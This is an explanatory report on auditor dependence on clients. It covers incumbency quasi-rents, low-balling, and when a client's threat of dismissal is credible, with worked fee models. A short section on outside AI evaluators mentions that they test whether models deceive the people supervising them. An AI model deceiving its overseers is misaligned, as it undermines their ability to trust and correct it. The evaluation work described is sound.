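# Incumbency quasi-rents and auditor dependence on clients

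## How audits are bought and what a quasi-rent is

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a short published opinion, which investors and lenders use to decide how much to trust the figures. The company chooses the firm, pays it and can replace it. A firm that already audits the company (the incumbent) often earns more from the engagement than it would save by giving it up. Economists call that surplus a quasi-rent. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that the surplus gives the client power over its auditor, because the client can take it away by dismissing the auditor.

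### Who hires, pays and dismisses the auditor

In the United States, much of the demand for audits comes from the law. The securities acts of 1933 and 1934 require companies that sell shares to the public to file accounts that independent accountants have examined. Congress briefly considered having the state do the work. The *Staff Report on Auditor Independence* (1994) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, recounts how witnesses from the profession argued in 1933 that private firms would do the job better and more cheaply than government auditors. A senator asked one of them who audited him, and he answered, "Our conscience."

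Under the resulting arrangement, the auditor owes its duty to one group and is paid by another. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the auditor's "ultimate allegiance" is to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public, none of whom negotiate the fee.

For a long time, a company's finance officer bought the audit. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, appointed by the profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), found in its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) that the corporate controller or treasurer usually arranged the audit with the accounting firm's partner, and that the board of directors sometimes ratified the deal. An audit is largely a check on that officer's work. The company still pays for the audit, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee, a group of board members,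 directly responsible for overseeing the auditor's engagement, as the SEC reminded committee members in its brochure *Audit Committees and Auditor Independence*.

Some critics in the 1970s wanted to pay auditors from a common pool, funded by a levy on all audited companies or a tax on securities trades. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities thought it mattered who could select the auditor, approve the fee and end the engagement, not who paid. In its view, a pool would improve nothing if management could still change auditors, and payment by the company would do no harm if independent directors made the choice. DeAngelo's argument starts from the same premise.

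### What an opinion can be, and which one a client wants

Most audits end in a clean opinion, which means the auditor believes the accounts give a fair picture under the accepted accounting rules. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named matter, such as overvalued inventory. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor gives a going-concern opinion when there is substantial doubt that the company will still be in business a year later, even though its accounts may be fair.

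Going-concern warnings are rare, even for companies in trouble. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied 6,747 US companies audited by one of the largest accounting firms in fiscal 1996. Only 3.8 percent of them received a going-concern warning, as did 9.2 percent of the 2,439 that had a loss or negative cash flow from operations.

Qualified and adverse opinions hardly figure in that research, because the SEC does not accept accounts that have received either one over accounting principles. At a listed company, such a disagreement therefore has to end with the client changing the figures, the auditor giving in, or the auditor leaving. So much of the pressure on an auditor comes before the opinion is issued, during a dispute over a number in the draft accounts, and the opinion may be clean whichever side yielded.

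A sound company has little reason to quarrel with its auditor. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities observed that for a competent and honest finance manager, a clean opinion merely satisfies a requirement, and the manager will sensibly try to buy it as cheaply as possible. A company in difficulty has more at stake, and Arruñada (2000) argues in *Audit Quality* that it would like a dependent auditor whom outsiders believe to be independent. A flattering report lets the company borrow on better terms than its condition deserves, or put off the moment when a loan agreement allows the lender to step in. This works only while the lender trusts the auditor, because a lender who knows that the auditor gives in to the client will discount the report.

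In this report, an opinion is bent if it is more favourable than the auditor's own findings support. Those findings can include more than the auditor could prove in court. Arruñada emphasises that auditors pick up "soft" information that nobody else can verify, and that a report drawing on it is worth more to its readers. An auditor that drops an objection after hearing the client's explanation has not necessarily bent its opinion, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it has.

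### Finding a problem and reporting it

DeAngelo gave independence a more exact meaning than the everyday one. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote her definition of audit quality: the market's assessment of the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. That probability is a product of two others:

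Pr(discover and report) = Pr(discover) × Pr(report, given discovery)

The first factor measures competence. The second is independence in DeAngelo's sense, the probability that an auditor reports a problem it has found.

Suppose one auditor finds 90 of every 100 breaches and reports half of those it finds, while another finds only 45 and reports them all. Both report 45, so their quality is the same under this definition. Better training could double the second auditor's figure but would add at most five reports to the first's.

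The two failures look alike from outside. The discount drugstore chain Phar-Mor filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992, after investigators discovered that it had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. Its former auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect the fraud, but a federal jury still found them liable to a group of investors on fraud charges, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*. Someone reading the audit reports before the collapse could not have known which of the two probabilities was low, or whether both were.

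Finding a problem and reporting it are not fully separate. Arruñada points out that an auditor that would rather not report a problem can decide not to look for it, in which case its lack of independence shows up as a failure to find problems.

Since the 1930s the SEC has treated independence largely as a status that an accountant loses by holding shares in the client, borrowing from it or taking a post there. It also considers financial dependence. In 1993 it suspended, for at least 18 months, an accountant who drew about 75 percent of his annual income from his only audit client and had also been making decisions that belonged to the client's staff. DeAngelo, by contrast, treats independence as a matter of degree, so the same auditor can be more independent of one client than of another. A client's share of the auditor's income, even 75 percent, is only a rough measure of the client's leverage,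 because an auditor that loses a client also saves the cost of auditing it.

### Rent, quasi-rent and profit

Suppose the owner of a workshop buys a machine for $1,000 to make a part that only one customer uses. The machine lasts four years and has no scrap value. It costs $100 a year to run, and the customer pays $350 a year. This example ignores interest.

Each year the owner takes in $250 more than the costs they would avoid by stopping, and this excess is the quasi-rent. Over four years it adds up to $1,000, the price of the machine, so the venture makes no profit overall. Someone who looked only at the third year would see a $350 fee and $100 in costs and conclude that the customer was paying far too much.

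Rent in the strict sense is income beyond what was needed to persuade the owner to buy the machine. If a patent kept competitors out and the customer had to pay $500 a year, $150 of that would be rent. It would also be profit, because the owner would have bought the machine without it. The quasi-rent would be $400 a year, of which $250 would only repay the cost of the machine.

Once the machine is in the workshop, the owner earns more by running it at any fee above $100 than by scrapping it. If the customer cuts the fee to $150 in the second year, the owner will probably accept and never recover the $1,000. The best-known treatment of this problem in the economics of contracts is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). In its example, a publisher pays $5,500 a day to use a printing press. Of this, $1,500 covers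 operating costs and $4,000 repays the press, so its owner just breaks even. Moved elsewhere, the press would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

The publisher cannot necessarily take the whole $3,000. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands, the first can push the fee down only to about that level, a gain of $2,000 a day. Klein and colleagues call this part of the quasi-rent appropriable. Without a second publisher, all $3,000 would be exposed. They also insist that this does not require a monopoly in the usual sense. Any number of press owners may have competed for the contract, but the winner becomes exposed after installing a press that is costly to move.

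An auditor's knowledge of how one company keeps its records, and of which managers' explanations need checking twice, is worth almost nothing at another company, although knowledge of the industry is more transferable. Because little of the auditor's investment in learning about a client is useful elsewhere, the client could appropriate most of the quasi-rent.

The publisher wants money. An auditor's client may also press for a lower fee, but it can press for a more favorable report too, which harms people outside the contract. Klein and colleagues regard the threat to withdraw future business as a useful, cheap alternative to going to court when the other side cheats. The threat keeps quality up in ordinary trade because the customer making it suffers from bad work, but an audit client may benefit from bad work.

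### The argument in four steps

Applied to auditors, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The auditor invests in one client. It pays a start-up cost to learn the client's business and records, and that knowledge has little use elsewhere.
2. In later years the incumbent charges more than the cost it would avoid by leaving. It can do so because a rival would have to pay the start-up cost afresh, and because the client would bear a switching cost of its own. The difference is the quasi-rent.
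3. The client can end the engagement, and with it all the quasi-rents still to come.
4. An auditor that has found a problem therefore stands to lose money by reporting it, and the probability that it reports may fall.

Every step is open to challenge. Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that no empirical evidence yet showed that auditors' costs fall much as they learn a client. Without that fall, the start-up cost in the first step would be too small to matter. The third step holds only if the auditor has reason to believe the client's threat. The fourth can fail because an auditor with a reason to favour a client in its opinion may have a stronger reason not to. DeAngelo herself argued that an auditor caught favouring one client risks its quasi-rents from all the others, and concluded that large firms, with many clients to lose, would be more independent.

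### Low first fees and the debate around 1980

The question arose when it did because first audits were suspiciously cheap. The profession had long considered open price competition improper, but by the late 1970s court and regulatory decisions were weakening that attitude. Companies that had recently changed auditors told the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities that firms were ready to set billing rates as much as 50 percent below normal. Firms were also accused of what is now called low-balling, which means setting the first fee below first-period cost and expecting to make up the loss later. The commission could not confirm these accusations because it twice tried to study how firms set their fees and could not get the information.

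The commission nevertheless judged the practice a threat to independence and asked the AICPA's ethics division to consider it. An ethics ruling already barred an auditor from reporting on a client that owed it more than one year's fees, on the ground that the debt gave the auditor an interest in the client's financial success. The commission reasoned that an early loss awaiting recovery "creates the same condition". The analogy is loose in an important way, because a client that dismisses its auditor still owes any unpaid fees but does not owe next year's, so it can threaten the auditor with the loss of that future income.

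Regulators, as well as the commission, were watching the profession closely in these years. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC responded to congressional investigations in 1978 by requiring companies to disclose the other services they bought from their auditors, a rule it repealed in 1982. In its report to Congress, the SEC (1980) described a sense of "expectation and urgency" about what the profession would do to raise public confidence, including in accountants' independence. DeAngelo's papers appeared in 1981 and reversed the earlier explanation. In her account, firms bid down the first fee to compete for the later income. The low first fee is therefore a result of that competition, and the pressure on the auditor comes from the later fees.

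### AI evaluators

Developers of AI models also let outsiders examine their work. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models, often before release. They report on what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and on how it behaves, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. They depend on the developer for access when they test a model before release, and in some cases for a fee. Their reports have no standard forms comparable to the clean or going-concern opinion.

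## How start-up and switching costs turn into future rents

DeAngelo's pricing model assumes that a client buys an audit every year, with no end date. It has four inputs: the auditor's recurring cost for one year's audit, A; the auditor's start-up cost, K; the client's switching cost, S; and the discount rate, r, which converts future money to its present value. These determine two fees, F1 for the first year of an engagement and F for each year after it.

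In *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, Chu, Simunic and colleagues use the model to study audit fees in US cities and describe what makes up the two one-off costs. A new auditor has to learn the client's business and records and judge whether its key people are competent and honest. The client spends time comparing bids and then has to teach the new audit team how the company works.

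### Deriving the fees

An auditor that wins a new client receives F1 in the first year and spends A + K. In every later year it receives F and spends A. An income of F − A a year, starting one year from now and never ending, is worth (F − A)/r today. The whole engagement is therefore worth

F1 − A − K + (F − A)/r

Auditors with identical costs compete for the client by cutting F1 until this value reaches zero. Anyone asking for more would lose to a rival willing to accept a slightly smaller profit. That gives the first fee in terms of the later one:

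F1 = A + K − (F − A)/r

The later fee depends on what else the client could do. Each year it can stay and pay F, or it can switch, pay a newcomer's first fee and bear the switching cost. A year after a switch the newcomer is itself the incumbent and charges F as well, so the two choices differ only in the current year. The client gains nothing by leaving as long as F is no higher than F1 + S. The incumbent charges exactly that much. Substituting the first fee into F = F1 + S gives

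F = A + K + S − (F − A)/r

and collecting the terms in F − A gives

(F − A)(1 + r)/r = K + S

F = A + r(K + S)/(1 + r)

Putting this back into the expression for the first fee gives

F1 = A + K − (K + S)/(1 + r)

The stake, Q, is what the incumbent loses if the client dismisses it after paying the current fee. It is the present value of all the later quasi-rents:

Q = (F − A)/r = (K + S)/(1 + r)

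If an audit costs 100 a year, the start-up cost is 30, the switching cost is 20 and the discount rate is 10 percent, then the later fee is 104.55, the first fee is 84.55 and the stake is 45.45. A client that switched would pay the new auditor 84.55 and bear 20 in switching costs, a total of 104.55, the same as the incumbent's fee. If the incumbent charged 106, the client would save 1.45 by leaving.

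The incumbent can charge only 4.55 a year above its cost, even though replacing it would cost 50, because the client can always stay now and switch next year. At a 10 percent discount rate, putting off the 50 by a year is worth 50 − 45.45 = 4.55. The incumbent can charge this amount every year, and the charges from next year on have a present value of 45.45, which is its stake in keeping the client. If the client dismisses it before this year's audit starts, the incumbent also loses this year's 4.55, for a total loss of 50, or K + S.

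The client does not overpay over the whole engagement, because the present value of its fees (84.55 + 1,045.45 = 1,130) equals the present value of the auditor's costs. As with the workshop machine, the auditor's later income only repays an earlier outlay.

The same pattern appears wherever customers find it costly to change supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2001), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call it "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and note that in the simplest cases it does not harm the buyer, because sellers compete away the later gains in advance. They add that this can fail, for example when short-sighted buyers leave part of the later gains with the seller, or when sellers waste part of them competing for customers.

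### What makes the stake larger or smaller

The formula for Q does not include the recurring cost A. The table shows what happens to the example when one number changes at a time.

| Case | A | K | S | r | F1 | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 30 | 20 | 10% | 84.55 | 104.55 | 45.45 |
| Audit ten times as costly | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 10% | 984.55 | 1,004.55 | 45.45 |
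| Higher start-up cost | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 89.09 | 109.09 | 90.91 |
| No switching cost | 100 | 30 | 0 | 10% | 102.73 | 102.73 | 27.27 |
| No start-up cost | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10% | 81.82 | 101.82 | 18.18 |
| Higher discount rate | 100 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 88.33 | 108.33 | 41.67 |

An auditor with a fee of about 1,005 has no more to lose than one with a fee of about 105 if the start-up and switching costs are the same for both clients. In practice, these costs probably differ. Chu and colleagues argue that the combined cost of a change rises with the client's size and is higher when the new auditor's office is small, because a small office has fewer spare people with the right knowledge. A large fee therefore suggests that the auditor has a lot to lose, but it is an unreliable sign.

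The later fee always exceeds the first fee by the switching cost, S. With no switching cost, the two fees are equal and comparing them shows no discount, but the auditor still spends 130 in the first year to earn 102.73. Low-balling can therefore occur even when the fee doesn't change from year to year.

The formula overstates the value of quasi-rents because it assumes that an engagement lasts for ever. The error is moderate for clients that stay a long time. In the example, the first ten years account for 27.93 of the 45.45 total, and the first twenty for 38.70. Long engagements are common. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) cites Financial Reporting Council figures showing that, in 2012, about half of the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, had kept the same auditor for more than ten years, and about a quarter for more than twenty.

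### The first-year loss is already spent

In the first year the auditor spends 130 and receives 84.55, a loss of 45.45. Competition drives the value of the whole engagement to zero, so this loss equals the stake, which is what the auditor expects to get back in later years.

This makes it easy to blame the loss for the pressure on the auditor, as the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities did in 1978. The concern persisted, and NASBA (2010), the association of US state accountancy boards, had a committee study how auditing at a loss affects independence. The committee called low-balling an "elephant in the room" in talks among regulators.

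DeAngelo argues that the first-year loss is sunk. An auditor in its third year with a client has already lost the 45.45, whatever opinion it gives, but it can still lose its future quasi-rents. Another auditor might have faced no competition for its client, charged the full 130 in the first year and made no loss. If both auditors now charge 104.55, each would lose 45.45 on dismissal.

A ban on low-balling could make auditors more dependent on their clients. Suppose a regulator forbids any first fee below first-year cost. A client that switches now pays the new auditor 130 and bears 20 in switching costs itself, so the incumbent can charge 150 every year. The incumbent's quasi-rent rises from 4.55 to 50 a year, and its stake in keeping the client rises from 45.45 to 500. Auditors would probably find other ways to compete, such as offering free advice, so the true effect would be smaller, but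 the ban would still increase the dependence that the regulator wanted to reduce.

Fixing the later fees would work better. If the auditor signed a binding contract to charge 100 in every later year, it would ask for 130 in the first year and lose nothing if dismissed afterwards. The client would still pay 1,130 in present value. The auditor has a stake in keeping the client because the two agree on one fee at a time. Farrell and Klemperer regard this as typical of markets with switching costs, where the buyer cares about a series of purchases but the contract often covers only the present one.

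An auditor whose yearly fee stays below A loses money on the client every year and would be better off without it, so the auditor has little reason to fear dismissal. It may, however, be tempted to save money by doing less work.

### Whether an auditor's costs really fall

Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument "essentially mechanistic", because everything in it follows from competitive bidding and a learning curve that she assumed. They objected that nobody had shown such a curve, but this objection affects only K. If an auditor's first year with a client costs no more than its fifth, K is zero and the stake in the example drops from 45.45 to 18.18. The remaining stake comes from S, the client's own cost of changing auditor, so the argument still holds in a weaker form unless S is also negligible.

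Both costs are hard to observe. Nearly thirty years after Simunic and Stein wrote, Chu and colleagues knew of no research that had measured them directly, and they used the relative size of clients and audit offices as a stand-in. Studies of first-year fees are at best an indirect test, because the gap between the two fees depends on S and not on K. These tests are also disputed, and Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019) found significant bias in them.

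### Auditors with different costs

DeAngelo assumed that all auditors do equally good work at the same recurring cost. Gigler and Penno (1995), in *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets and its Effect on the Demand*, let costs differ. An auditor with lower costs than its rivals can earn a rent from that alone, and Gigler and Penno showed that when costs differ, switching costs may reduce auditors' rents, to the client's benefit.

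An invented example shows one way this can happen. Two auditors compete for a client over two years, and interest is zero. The first audit costs either of them 100. In the second year, an auditor with idle staff can do the work for 80, while a busy one still needs 100. Each has an even chance of being idle, and each knows the other's cost when they bid. The table gives second-year earnings in the four equally likely cases, first without a switching cost and then with one of 10.

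| Second-year cost (incumbent / rival) | Earnings, S = 0 | Earnings, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | nobody earns anything | incumbent earns 10 |
| 80 / 80 | nobody earns anything | incumbent earns 10 |
| 80 / 100 | incumbent earns 20 | incumbent earns 30 |
| 100 / 80 | rival earns 20 | rival earns 10 |
| Average | incumbent 5, rival 5 | incumbent 12.5, rival 2.5 |

Without the switching cost, both auditors expect to earn 5 in the second year whoever did the first audit, so neither will take a loss to win it, and the first fee is 100. With the switching cost, being the incumbent is worth 10 more than being the rival, so both cut their first bid to 90. The winner takes a loss of 10 on the first audit and then earns 12.5 on average in the second year, for an expected profit of 2.5 over the two years, the same as the rival's. The client's expected bill falls from 195 to 192.5, including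 the cost of occasional switches.

The auditors' profits have halved, but an auditor that lost its incumbency would give up nothing in the first version of the example and 10 in the second. So even if switching costs lower what auditors earn over the whole engagement, they can make auditors more dependent by raising what they can still lose in the second year.

Gigler and Penno use their result to explain why clients may do things that look suspicious, such as spending too little on their accounting systems or buying advisory work from their own auditor when a rival has offered the identical work for less. In their model, the advisory purchase is a consequence of imperfect competition, though an outsider could take it for a hidden reward to a lenient auditor.

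### An incumbent that knows more than its rivals

In DeAngelo's model, the incumbent always sets a fee that keeps the client, but real companies do change auditors. One explanation is that the incumbent knows how hard a client is to audit and outside bidders do not.

*Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* works through such a case, in which three clients in four cost an outsider 100 to audit and the fourth costs 140, an average of 110. If the outsider always bid 110, the incumbent would bid just under 110 for the easy clients and leave it the difficult ones, at a loss of 30 each. This is the winner's curse, in which the outsider tends to win when the job is worth less than it thought. To avoid it, outsiders vary their bids between 110 and 140, and the incumbent can expect to earn 10 on an easy client. It would earn this even if K and S were both zero.

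The paper argues that this "information rent" is less dangerous than DeAngelo's quasi-rent because the client cannot tell whether its auditor is earning one and takes the lowest bid, so it cannot credibly threaten to take the rent away. The argument is informal, since the model covers a single period and contains no dispute over an opinion. It also leaves out that the auditor knows what it earns and may fear dismissal whether or not the client knows how much the auditor would lose.

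Auditor switches are also harder to interpret when outsiders know less. In the model in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, clients that are costly to audit are more likely to switch, and those that switch pay less on average and receive favourable reports more often. This happens because the new auditor won the job after underestimating it, but from outside it looks as if the company was shopping for a lenient opinion.

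### What investors can see

Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, attributed low first fees to the effect of later income on what auditors are willing to attest. This explanation does not depend on K or on any difference in cost between first and repeat audits.

The explanation depends on investors being unable to see that a client pays its auditor more than the audit costs. If they could see it, they would suspect the auditor of wanting to please the client and would trust its reports less, so the client would gain nothing from the extra payment. If they cannot see it, the extra payment may buy a friendlier report that investors still believe, and auditors will cut their first-year fees to win clients who will later overpay. Making the quasi-rents public would remove the reason for the later overpayments, and therefore for the first-year discounts.

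In DeAngelo's model, fees are the same even if everyone knows every number, so it differs from Dye's on what disclosure would do. In Dye's model, the quasi-rent is closer to a payment for leniency, while in DeAngelo's it is a by-product of learning and switching costs, and a client may or may not exploit it.

Dye's mechanism calls for more disclosure than publishing fees. The audit fees of US public companies are available to researchers from 2000 onwards, but they don't show what the audits cost. In DeAngelo's example, an investor who saw the fee of 104.55 would still have to estimate the cost of 100, and a five percent margin of error would be enough to hide the entire quasi-rent.

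In Dye's model, a company generally keeps its auditor if both have the same information and the accounts can convey it. If the company knows more than the auditor but its reports reflect only what the auditor knows, dismissal becomes more likely as the company's information improves or the auditor's worsens. Some companies that dismiss their auditor may therefore have good reason to think the auditor is too pessimistic.

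### Clients that do not invite other bids

The threat of a rival bid keeps the later fee down to 104.55, but clients do not always invite rivals to bid. Adams, Bedard and Johnstone (2005), in *Information Asymmetry and Competitive Bidding in Auditing*, found that clients with a greater risk of fraud were less likely to ask prospective auditors for competing bids. Their explanation is that these clients want few people looking into the company, which a bidder has to do before it can name a price. If so, competition restrains the incumbent's fee least at the companies where an auditor is most likely to find something the client wants to hide.

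Other clients have few auditors to choose from. Simunic and Stein noted that a company about to sell shares to the public will often leave a satisfactory local audit firm for a well-known national one. After that, it may not regard a local firm as a real alternative. Large companies also need an audit office big enough to serve them. Chu and colleagues found that, among US public companies from 2000 to 2011, incumbent auditors' fees rose steadily as the number of local offices large enough for the client fell.

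In DeAngelo's model, weak competition raises only the first fee, because auditors bid against one another only at the start and the incumbent then prices against a rival that would accept zero profit. Chu and colleagues point out that in practice weak competition may raise fees in every year. If each rival requires a profit of 10 on any new engagement, the later fee in the original example rises to 105.45 and the stake to 54.55. The stake then exceeds the first-year loss of 44.55 by the 10 of profit, so an auditor facing little competition has more to lose than its initial discount suggests.

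Incumbents' responses to rival bids partly fit this picture. *How do auditors respond to competition?* (2022) applied machine learning to patterns in how competing audit firms looked up public companies' filings, to infer when those companies were taking bids. Bidding was associated with modest fee concessions, as expected if incumbents normally charge somewhat more than they need to. But the incumbents' audits were also better in bidding years, even though that is when auditors have most reason to worry about keeping the client.

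### How the two sides divide the saving

Reynolds and Francis describe the relationship in DeAngelo's argument as a bilateral monopoly, in which each side has only the other to deal with once the engagement is under way. In the example, staying together saves the auditor and client a combined 50, the start-up cost plus the switching cost. DeAngelo assumes that the incumbent sets the fee, so the incumbent keeps the full 50.

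A client that bargains well may keep some of the 50. If the client and the incumbent split it evenly, the later fee falls to 102.27 and the stake halves to 22.73. Competing auditors, expecting less later income, raise the first fee to 107.27. A client that carried out its threat to switch would then spend 127.27 that year instead of 102.27, a loss of 25, whereas it would lose nothing by switching if the incumbent set the fee.

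## When the threat of dismissal is credible, and who can make it

A client can use the stake against its auditor only if the auditor believes that the client would leave. In the running example, with a yearly audit cost of 100, a start-up cost of 30 and a switching cost of 20, an incumbent that loses the client after collecting its fee gives up 45.45. The client bears the switching cost and may also face problems that the model leaves out, such as late accounts and questions from lenders about why the old auditor left during an argument over the figures.

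### What it costs the client to leave

The 20 deters the client less than one might expect, because the incumbent has already built it into the price. Staying and leaving both cost the client 104.55 this year, so the client would leave for any small advantage in having a different auditor. If the incumbent charged 104 to be safe, the client would lose 0.55 by leaving, but would still leave for an advantage worth more than that.

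But a client that can leave without loss may also have nothing to gain by leaving. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, modelled how the value of being the incumbent affects independence. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* reports their conclusion that this value threatens independence only in limited circumstances, and adds that in their model clients gain nothing by threatening dismissal when auditors hold all the bargaining power. DeAngelo's prices show why. The new auditor would be the incumbent next year and would also charge 104.55, so the client would go to the trouble of changing auditors and be no better off.

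The threat is also less credible because dismissing the auditor after an unwelcome opinion does not reverse the opinion. The client would do it only to influence next year's opinion or to show future auditors that it carries out its threats. If the dispute was over a one-time transaction, next year's opinion gives the client little reason to dismiss the auditor. The client has much more reason to do so if the dispute recurs every year, as with when to record the income from long contracts.

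### Whether a successor would be more lenient

A client's threat to dismiss its auditor is credible only if the client expects something from a new auditor that it can't get from the current one. A lower fee isn't enough, because the cost of switching cancels out the discount. The client must therefore expect a new auditor to be more likely to give the opinion the client wants.

Șabac (2001), in a doctoral thesis called *Accounting for the Horizon*, built a model of audit pricing in which all auditors are identical and agree on auditing questions. A manager's threat of dismissal is therefore not credible, and quasi-rents do not harm independence. Magee and Tseng's conclusions also depend heavily on whether auditors disagree.

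Auditors disagree most on the questions that matter to a company in difficulty. Two competent firms can differ on how many of the same loans borrowers will repay, or on whether a company with a given cash forecast will last the year. A client that moves to the more optimistic firm gets a favourable opinion that the new auditor honestly holds. Readers may still be misled, since they don't know that the client picked this auditor for its optimism. But if the old auditor expects the move and drops its objection to keep the client, it gives an opinion it doesn't believe.

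Even when all auditors read evidence in the same way, the credibility of the threat depends on how the client and its incumbent expect rival firms to behave. If both believe that rivals would give in to keep their own quasi-rents, the client can easily replace an incumbent that holds out. If they believe that rivals would hold out too, the client has no more compliant firm to switch to. Either belief is possible with the same identical auditors, and each tends to confirm itself.

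### A rule for when the client leaves

Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, turned the condition into a rule. Let g be the increase in the probability of a clean opinion that the client expects from changing auditors, and C what a qualified opinion would cost it, for example through dearer loans. The client leaves if

g × C > S

Suppose a qualified opinion would cost the client 100. The incumbent has a 30 percent chance of giving a clean opinion, and a successor would have a 60 percent chance. Changing auditors is then worth (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30 to the client, which is more than the switching cost of 20, so the client leaves. If the successor's chance were only 40 percent, the gain would be 10 and the client would stay.

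This version of the rule leaves fees out, which is right if the newcomer would charge as much as the incumbent. In DeAngelo's model the newcomer is cheaper, and the difference counts in favour of leaving:

g × C > S − (F − F1)

F − F1 equals S in that model, so the right-hand side is zero. The table shows how large the gain from a friendlier successor must be under four ways of setting the fees.

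| How the fees are set | Cost of staying this year | Cost of leaving this year | Gain (g × C) needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in DeAngelo's model | 104.55 | 104.55 | above 0 |
| Newcomer charges the same as the incumbent | 104.55 | 124.55 | above 20 |
| Client and incumbent split the saving evenly | 102.27 | 127.27 | above 25 |
| Incumbent cuts this year's fee as far as it can afford | 54.55 | 104.55 | above 50 |

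If the client and auditor split the saving evenly, the client loses more by leaving and the auditor loses less by being dismissed (22.73 instead of 45.45). A client that bargains well over fees therefore has a weaker threat to dismiss the auditor over an opinion.

The last row describes an incumbent that refuses to change its opinion but tries to keep the client with a one-year discount. It can charge as little as 54.55, a loss of 45.45 this year, because it expects to earn that much back later. A client that expects to gain 30 by leaving would stay for a discount of slightly more than 30. So a credible threat may lead to a cheaper audit and no change in the opinion. But the discount may not satisfy the person making the threat. A finance director who wants to keep a bad investment out of the accounts does not personally benefit when the company saves 30 on its audit.

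### How rival auditors may respond to a dismissal

A client that has just dismissed its auditor may have to pay more for the next one. DeAngelo's model assumes that an engagement never ends, but Șabac notes that auditors of public US companies stayed for about 18 years on average in the mid-1970s, and about 10 years by later estimates. In Șabac's model, everyone expects an engagement to last a certain number of years. The longer auditors expect to stay, the more they are willing to lose in the first year to win the engagement.

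Dismissing an auditor early can lead rival auditors to expect a shorter tenure with the client and so to charge more in the first year. Suppose a newcomer would earn 4.55 a year above its costs after the first year. If it expected ten such years, it could afford a first-year loss of 27.93. If it concluded from the dismissal that this client keeps auditors for only three more years, it could afford a loss of only 11.30. Its first fee would rise from 102.07 to 118.70, so the client's reputation would cost it 16.63. If a qualified opinion costs the client 100, the successor's chance of giving a clean opinion would now have to be about 17 percentage points higher than was needed before to justify the switch.

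Șabac concludes that low-balling protects independence, at least until the expected term runs out. The protection depends on rivals noticing the early dismissal and blaming the client for it, which they may not do if the client can present it as routine. The protection is also limited in size, because a company may be willing to pay 16.63 more for its next audit if a qualified opinion would put its loans at risk.

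Șabac suggests a way to test this account against Magee and Tseng's. In Șabac's model, initial fees are lower where clients keep their auditors longer. Magee and Tseng assume that outside events determine when the engagement ends, and they predict no such connection.

### What investors can learn from a switch

In Teoh's model, audit opinions stay informative even though clients can threaten to dismiss their auditors and sometimes carry out the threat, and a change of auditor can even be good news about the company. An example with invented figures shows how both are possible.

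In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 80 are sound and 20 are in trouble. Without any threats, auditors give clean opinions to 76 of the sound companies and 4 of the troubled ones, so 95 percent of the companies with clean opinions are sound. If 8 more troubled companies get clean opinions by threatening or replacing their auditors, that share falls to 76 of 88, or 86 percent. An investor who knows about the threats will trust a clean opinion less, but the chance that a company with one is sound is still higher than the 80 percent the investor would assume without any opinion. A clean opinion would lose all its value only if troubled companies got one as often as sound companies do.

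The switching rule helps to prevent that. A company in obvious trouble expects to gain little from switching, because most new auditors would see the trouble too. Suppose a qualified opinion costs a company 100 and switching auditors costs 20. If switching would raise the troubled company's chance of a clean opinion from 10 to 20 percent, the switch is worth only 10 and the company will not make it. If a sound company's auditor has misread a large contract, a new auditor might raise its chance from 50 to 95 percent, which makes the switch worth 45. When only sound companies like this one find switching worthwhile, investors should take a switch as good news.

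The conclusion would reverse if lenient auditors were available. If the troubled company could find one that raised its chance from 10 to 50 percent, it would switch, while a sound company with an accurate auditor would stay. Investors therefore need to know whether the new auditor is more accurate than the old one or merely easier to satisfy, but they can't tell from the switch alone. Dye's argument that a dismissed auditor may have been too pessimistic has the same problem.

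### Who decides on renewal

So far we have treated the client as a single party, but a company's owners and managers may want different things from an audit. If a manager has inflated the profits that determine their bonus, the owners would want to know and the manager would want to hide it. Quasi-rents give the auditor a reason to please whoever decides on next year's engagement, so their effect on the audit depends on who makes that decision.

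In the model in Lee and Gu (1998), *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, the owner has the power to dismiss the auditor, and the manager may collude with the auditor by paying on the side for the owner to be misinformed. They find that low-balling, combined with the auditor's legal liability, is an efficient way for the owner to deal with this collusion. Low-balling can replace some legal liability, costs less to operate than a flat fee, and can make the auditor more independent of the manager.

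In the running example, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the owner discovers the collusion and dismisses the auditor. An auditor with a stake of 45.45 then expects to lose 18.18 by colluding, so the manager would have to offer more than that. An auditor whose fee only covers its costs each year has no such income to lose, so it would have to face an expected legal penalty of 18.18 to be deterred equally. The first-year loss works like a deposit that the auditor gets back over the years if it stays honest.

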